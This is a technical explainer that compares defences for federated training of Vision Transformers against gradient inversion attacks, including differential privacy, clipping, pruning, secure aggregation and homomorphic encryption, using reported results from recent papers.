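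The privacy budget, ε, limits how much more certain someone who sees the output can become that a particular person's data was used. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If a server's operator puts the chance that a client trained on a certain photograph at 1%, an update can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, 36% when ε is 4 and 97% when ε is 8. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that treats an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy.

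Gaussian noise satisfies a slightly weaker version of the definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare outcomes that exceed the limit. Two releases with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the definition with budget ε₁ + ε₂. Finer accounting gives smaller totals, but every training round still weakens the privacy guarantee.

### Clipping, then noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For a batch of B examples, each step works as follows.

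1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every example.
2. Clip each one to a maximum length C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by B.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

The noise has length about σC√m over m entries, so it grows with the size of the network. For ViT-B/16, √m is about 9,300. With σ = 1, the noise is therefore about 9,300 times as long as one image's clipped gradient, and about nine times as long as the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients that all point the same way. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and mostly cancels over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient accumulates.

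Large batches help, and so does training fewer weights. A ViT-Small with rank-16 LoRA trains 442,368 weights, for which √m is only 665.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain that the noisy gradient also points further from the true one as training progresses, because gradients shrink but the noise doesn't.

Noise protects a client from the server only if the client adds it before sending its update. Noise that the server adds after averaging protects only against people who see the finished model. Jin and colleagues note that adding noise to each client's update generally reduces accuracy a lot, because the privacy guarantee requires a large amount of noise.

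Memory is another practical problem, because storing 1,000 separate gradients of ViT-B/16 in 32-bit numbers would take 344 gigabytes. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) reduces memory use by projecting gradients onto fewer dimensions, and applies the method to ViT-Base with batches of 1,000 and privacy budgets from 1 to 8.

### Why layer normalisation suits clipping

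Clipping works only if each example has its own gradient, as it does in a Vision Transformer. Layer normalisation uses the statistics of a single token and attention mixes tokens only within an image, so changing one image does not change the gradients of the others. The sum of the clipped gradients therefore changes by at most 2C, where C is the clipping threshold.

Batch normalisation breaks DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. It subtracts a mean computed over the whole batch, so changing one image changes the activations and gradients of every other image. Each of the B clipped gradients can then move by up to 2C, where C is the clipping norm, and noise scaled to a single example no longer hides the change. The layer's running averages also leak information if the client shares them without noise. Convolutional networks trained with DP-SGD therefore need a different kind of normalisation.

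Layer normalisation makes the differential privacy guarantee possible, but private training can still be inaccurate. *PrivacyBench* (2026) compares a ResNet-18 with a ViT-Base on medical images and reports severe convergence failures when federated learning is combined with differential privacy.

### Accuracy of privately trained transformers

The clearest recent comparison is in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Action Recognition via Differentially Private Selective Tuning and Efficient Communication* (2026), which tests MViT-B, a video transformer pretrained on one human-action dataset and fine-tuned on another, UCF101. With two federated clients, ε = 1.33 and δ = 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning the whole network gave an accuracy of 22.42%. Fine-tuning only selected parts raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points and cut the running time by almost half. The higher accuracy is consistent with the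 √m in the noise formula, though a smaller set of trained weights can also be easier to fit in a few rounds.

Accuracy can stay high at even smaller privacy budgets when clients share very little. In *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025), clients share class prototypes, which summarise the class tokens of their images. Adding Laplace noise to the prototypes at ε = 0.2 lowered accuracy from 95.46% to 93.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.52% to 91.16% on Tiny-ImageNet. When the data was divided differently among clients, accuracy fell by 1.8 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively.

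These losses are small, but the guarantee covers only the prototypes, and the budget applies to a single release. The client adds fresh noise each time it shares a prototype, so by simple addition, ten releases of the same prototype would bring the total ε to 2.

Training from scratch is harder because the network has to learn everything from noisy gradients. *FIBER* (2026) trains a ViT-Small from random weights on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, using an optimiser that filters the noise and corrects Adam's step sizes for that filtering. This optimiser converges faster and reaches higher accuracy than ordinary Adam with private gradients. At ε = 4, though, the formal limit is already loose, as the 36% in the earlier example shows.

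### Tests of noise and clipping against attacks

Badiya and colleagues, in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, tested each step separately on a ViT-Small with LoRA. They attacked single CIFAR-10 images with the generator-based attack GIAS, once with frozen position embeddings and once with the trainable ones they add to every block.

| Client's defence | SSIM, frozen positions | SSIM, trained positions |
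|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to norm 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Noise of 0.01 per entry | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Noise of 0.1 per entry | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noise, then clipping | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Clipping did almost nothing to weaken the attack because, with one image, it multiplies the whole gradient by a single number, and the attack compares only gradient directions. It wouldn't stop exact recovery from the patch and position embeddings either, because both sides of the equation S = DᵀX shrink by the same factor. Clipping each image's gradient separately in a batch changes the weights in the average, but it still doesn't hide any information by itself.

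The stronger noise stopped the attack. Badiya and colleagues then ran full federated training with different strengths of clipping and noise, and found that stronger perturbation lowered both reconstruction quality and model accuracy.

None of these rows demonstrates differential privacy. Noise without clipping gives no guarantee, since nothing limits the length of an example's gradient. In the last row, the client did clip, but only after adding the noise. If it had clipped to 4 first and then added noise of 0.1, a single step would still have an ε in the hundreds. Defeating a known attack can therefore take far less noise than a meaningful guarantee requires. Whether to rely on the smaller amount depends on how confident one is that attacks won't improve.

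Noise levels are also hard to compare across models. Lu and colleagues found that the noise thresholds for their closed-form attack depended on the noise's size relative to the gradient's norm. A client using rank-128 LoRA and trained positions shares roughly 3.8 million values, so noise of 0.01 per entry has a norm of about 20. The same noise on all of ViT-B/16 would have a norm of 93.

### Adding noise to the image

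Jiang and colleagues' shadow defence puts the noise into the training images and tries to place it where an attacker would learn most. As Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, explain it, the client first trains a generator on public images, which then plays the part of the attacker. During federated training, the client takes these steps:

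1. It makes a trial update on its real images.
2. It fine-tunes the generator to reconstruct those images, and turns the result into a map of where noise is needed.
3. It reduces the noise in regions that the classifier relies on, which it finds from the classifier's activation maps.
4. It adds the noise to the images, trains on them, and shares the result.

On chest X-rays, the defence lowered the reconstructions' PSNR by 3.73 decibels and their SSIM by 0.2. On the EyePACS eye images, it lowered them by 2.78 decibels and 0.166. These gains are moderate, and the defence offers no formal guarantee. An attack that inverts the gradient perfectly would recover the noisy image, so the defence protects the client only as far as the noise hides the content.

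The defence lowered the F1 score on chest X-rays by 0.043 with a Vision Transformer, a larger drop than with a convolutional network. F1 combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases found. The abstract's figure of less than 1% is relative to other defences, so it doesn't contradict this result.

Transformers may also benefit less from this method. Jiang and colleagues designed it partly to spoil the batch statistics that attackers use, and they increase the noise as training proceeds because those statistics become more accurate. Transformers use layer normalisation, which stores no such statistics. For them, the evidence that trained models are harder to invert would instead suggest strong noise early in training.

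### Pruning, and attacks that learn the defence

A client can compress its gradient by pruning it (setting all but the largest entries to zero) or by sending only the sign of each entry. The model trains nearly as well with either method, and the attacks that existed before 2022 failed against both, so compression then looked like a good alternative to differential privacy.

Wu and colleagues showed that those tests had overestimated the protection. The server can apply the client's defence to the gradients it uses to train their inversion network, so the network learns to invert defended gradients without needing a new objective. They tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with sign compression, with 99% pruning and with Gaussian noise of 0.1 per entry. The two older attacks had mean squared errors close to or above 0.1 under these defences, while the learned attack's error was as low as 0.012 with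 the noise.

Those networks were tiny compared with transformers, with 15,000 and 270,000 parameters. Noise of 0.1 per entry has a total length of 12 on the smaller one and would have a total length of about 930 on ViT-B/16. The larger network gives an attacker many more entries over which to average the noise, but it also makes this kind of inverter very hard to build, as described earlier.

Later tests by Ren and Zhang support the warning, but they don't include a transformer either. They use a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 16. The stronger attack, CI-Net, reconstructs images through a generative network.

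| Defence | Model accuracy | SSIM, attack of Geiping and colleagues | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Pruning works very well against the older attack and lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but CI-Net still recovers most of the image. CI-Net's success depends on the images, since pruning reduced its SSIM from 0.65 to 0.11 on ImageNet. It may also depend on the sigmoid activations, because Guo and colleagues found that a similar generator attack needed them.

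Pruning 90% of ViT-B/16's gradient would leave 8.6 million entries, or 57 for each pixel value of a photograph, and pruning 99% would leave almost six per pixel value. The zeros would prevent an exact solution for a single image, but the attacker wouldn't have too few entries for gradient matching. An attacker who knows the pruning rule can also compare only the surviving entries.

### Which gradients to withhold

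A client can withhold whole layers instead of dropping small entries everywhere. However, the layer ablations suggest that no single choice of layers stops every attack, because GradViT relies most on the last four layers, exact recovery on the embeddings, and the subspace attacks on early attention layers.

Similar evidence comes from language models. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) hid GPT-2's attention gradients, which make up 23% of the entries that the attack LAMP uses. Another attack, DAGER, then recovered nothing, because it works only from attention gradients. LAMP matches the whole gradient, and its reconstructions still shared many words with the originals, scoring 71 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Hiding a fifth of the layers was no better, with scores from 74 to 86 depending on which fifth was hidden.

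Gu and colleagues got better results by choosing individual entries to hide, starting with the largest. They had to hide 10% of the entries for GPT-2 and 40% for BERT to bring LAMP's score down to 20. On two small convolutional networks, hiding the largest 20% was enough to reach their target for images. Pruning does the reverse and keeps the largest entries, which helps explain why pruned gradients remain useful to a strong attack.

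A client that deleted its largest gradient entries would slow or stop its own training, and a layer that nobody shares can't benefit from the other clients' data. Encryption avoids both problems because the server can add up encrypted entries without reading them.

### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. The basic version, which Badiya and colleagues describe, uses pairwise masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a random seed and generates the same mask from it. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

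Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share −3, and clients 2 and 3 share 10. The lower-numbered client of each pair adds the mask.

- Client 1 sends 5 + 7 − 3 = 9.
- Client 2 sends 2 − 7 + 10 = 5.
- Client 3 sends 4 + 3 − 10 = −3.

The total is 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4, but no single message reveals a client's value. Secure aggregation doesn't affect accuracy. *PrivacyBench* found near-baseline results for ResNet-18 and ViT-Base with secure multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. The drawback is that clients have to exchange information in step with each other, and the protocol has to handle a phone dropping out and leaving its masks uncancelled.

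To an attacker, the sum of the clients' updates looks like the gradient of one large batch. Badiya and colleagues attacked the sum from four clients, and the results closely followed the total number of images.

| Set-up, with trained positions | Images in total | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| One client, batch of 4 | 4 | 0.628 |
| Four clients, one image each | 4 | 0.593 |
| One client, batch of 16 | 16 | 0.244 |
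| Four clients, four images each | 16 | 0.247 |

Secure aggregation therefore gives only moderate protection when a few clients with little data take part, but much stronger protection when there are many clients. If 100 clients each contribute 32 images, the summed update covers 3,200 images. Above about 570 images, far fewer than this, different batches can produce the same ViT-B/16 gradient. Summing over this many images also defeats the exact solution for single images and the token-subspace attacks.

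This assumes that the other clients are real. A server that controls all but one client can subtract the fake clients' updates from the sum to recover the real client's update.

Secure aggregation also lets each client add less noise for the same differential privacy guarantee. If N clients each add noise with variance σ²C²/N, the sum contains noise with variance σ²C², as much as one client would otherwise have to add alone. The individual updates are only weakly protected, but the server never sees them. Clients that leave out their share of the noise, or reveal it to the server, weaken the guarantee for everyone else.

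### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with numbers it can't read. In Jin and colleagues' system, the clients share a key that the server doesn't have. Each client encrypts its updated weights, the server computes the weighted average of the encrypted values, and the clients decrypt the result. The server can read neither the individual updates nor their average, so it has no gradient to invert.

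| Defence | What the server can read | Effect on accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy on the client | Noisy individual updates | Lower | Little extra computation beyond per-example gradients |
| Secure aggregation | The exact sum | None | Coordination, trouble with dropouts |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing that clients encrypt | None in principle | Much more computation and data |

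If all clients share one key, a single client that colludes with the server can expose everyone's updates. Threshold versions prevent this by requiring several clients to cooperate to decrypt.

Jin and colleagues put the usual overhead at about 15 times the computation and communication, and found that it grows in proportion to model size. ViT-B/16's 86 million weights take up 0.34 gigabytes, so each client would send roughly 5 gigabytes per round. Gu and colleagues give a range of 10 to 100 times, which would mean 3 to 34 gigabytes. Nvidia FLARE, an existing system, couldn't finish aggregating BERT on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and BERT is only slightly larger than ViT-B/16.

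Encryption may also reduce accuracy in practice. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) reports 95.05% accuracy with plain gradients and 85.35% with encrypted ones. The paper attributes such losses to the approximate arithmetic of CKKS, its encryption scheme. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, expect encryption to leave model performance exactly the same. Averaging needs only one multiplication per value, so a loss of about ten percentage points probably reflects that implementation more than encrypted averaging in general.

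The same medical system also lets clients send encrypted class tokens instead of gradients, which gave 90.02%. The tokens need encryption as much as gradients do. From unencrypted tokens, an attack based on ridge regression reconstructed one lung image at 72.66 decibels, which is practically perfect.

### Encrypting only part of a Vision Transformer

Encrypting only the most revealing entries reduces the overhead. In the method of Jin and colleagues, each client measures how much each parameter's gradient changes when the true output changes. These measurements are combined under encryption to select one set of parameters for all clients to encrypt. On LeNet, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of parameters stopped the attack of Zhu and colleagues, whereas 42.5% had to be encrypted when parameters were chosen at random. Jin and colleagues generally recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30%,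 plus the first and last layers.

That measurement takes a lot of computation for a transformer. Gu and colleagues measured something related, how the gradient responds to changes in the input, and even an approximation took almost an hour for BERT. Ranking entries by size requires no extra measurement, since the client has already computed the gradient.

With an overhead of 15 times for whatever the client encrypts, the upload per round for ViT-B/16 would depend on which parts of the network are encrypted, roughly as follows.

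| Encrypted gradients | Share of parameters | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.34 GB |
| Patch and position embeddings | 0.9% | 0.39 GB |
| Embeddings and attention | 34% | 2.0 GB |
| All | 100% | 5.2 GB |

Encrypting the embeddings adds little overhead and removes the equations that exact recovery relies on. It also still lets all clients train a shared position embedding, unlike freezing that embedding or keeping its gradient on the client. But the GradViT attack can work without the embeddings, as shown earlier.

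Encrypting the attention gradients as well would leave mainly the MLP gradients exposed. GradViT's reconstructions from MLP gradients were much worse but still better than noise. The MLP gradients also reveal a token subspace when the batch is small.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination as a defence on a Vision Transformer. Gu and colleagues tested attention-only encryption on text. Aso and colleagues found that their encrypted Vision Transformer withstood APRIL, but even a few zeros in the gradient can disrupt that attack, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would withstand GradViT. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) argues that no existing method, even with selective encryption, is efficient and scalable enough for complex models.

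Partial encryption doesn't give differential privacy either, unless the client adds noise to the unencrypted parameters. Without noise, their shared values are exact, and there is no formal limit on what they reveal. Jin and colleagues calculate that encrypting the most sensitive share p of the parameters reduces the total privacy budget ε to (1 − p)² of its value with noise alone. They assume Laplace noise on every unencrypted parameter and sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, encrypting 30% of the parameters would roughly halve ε.
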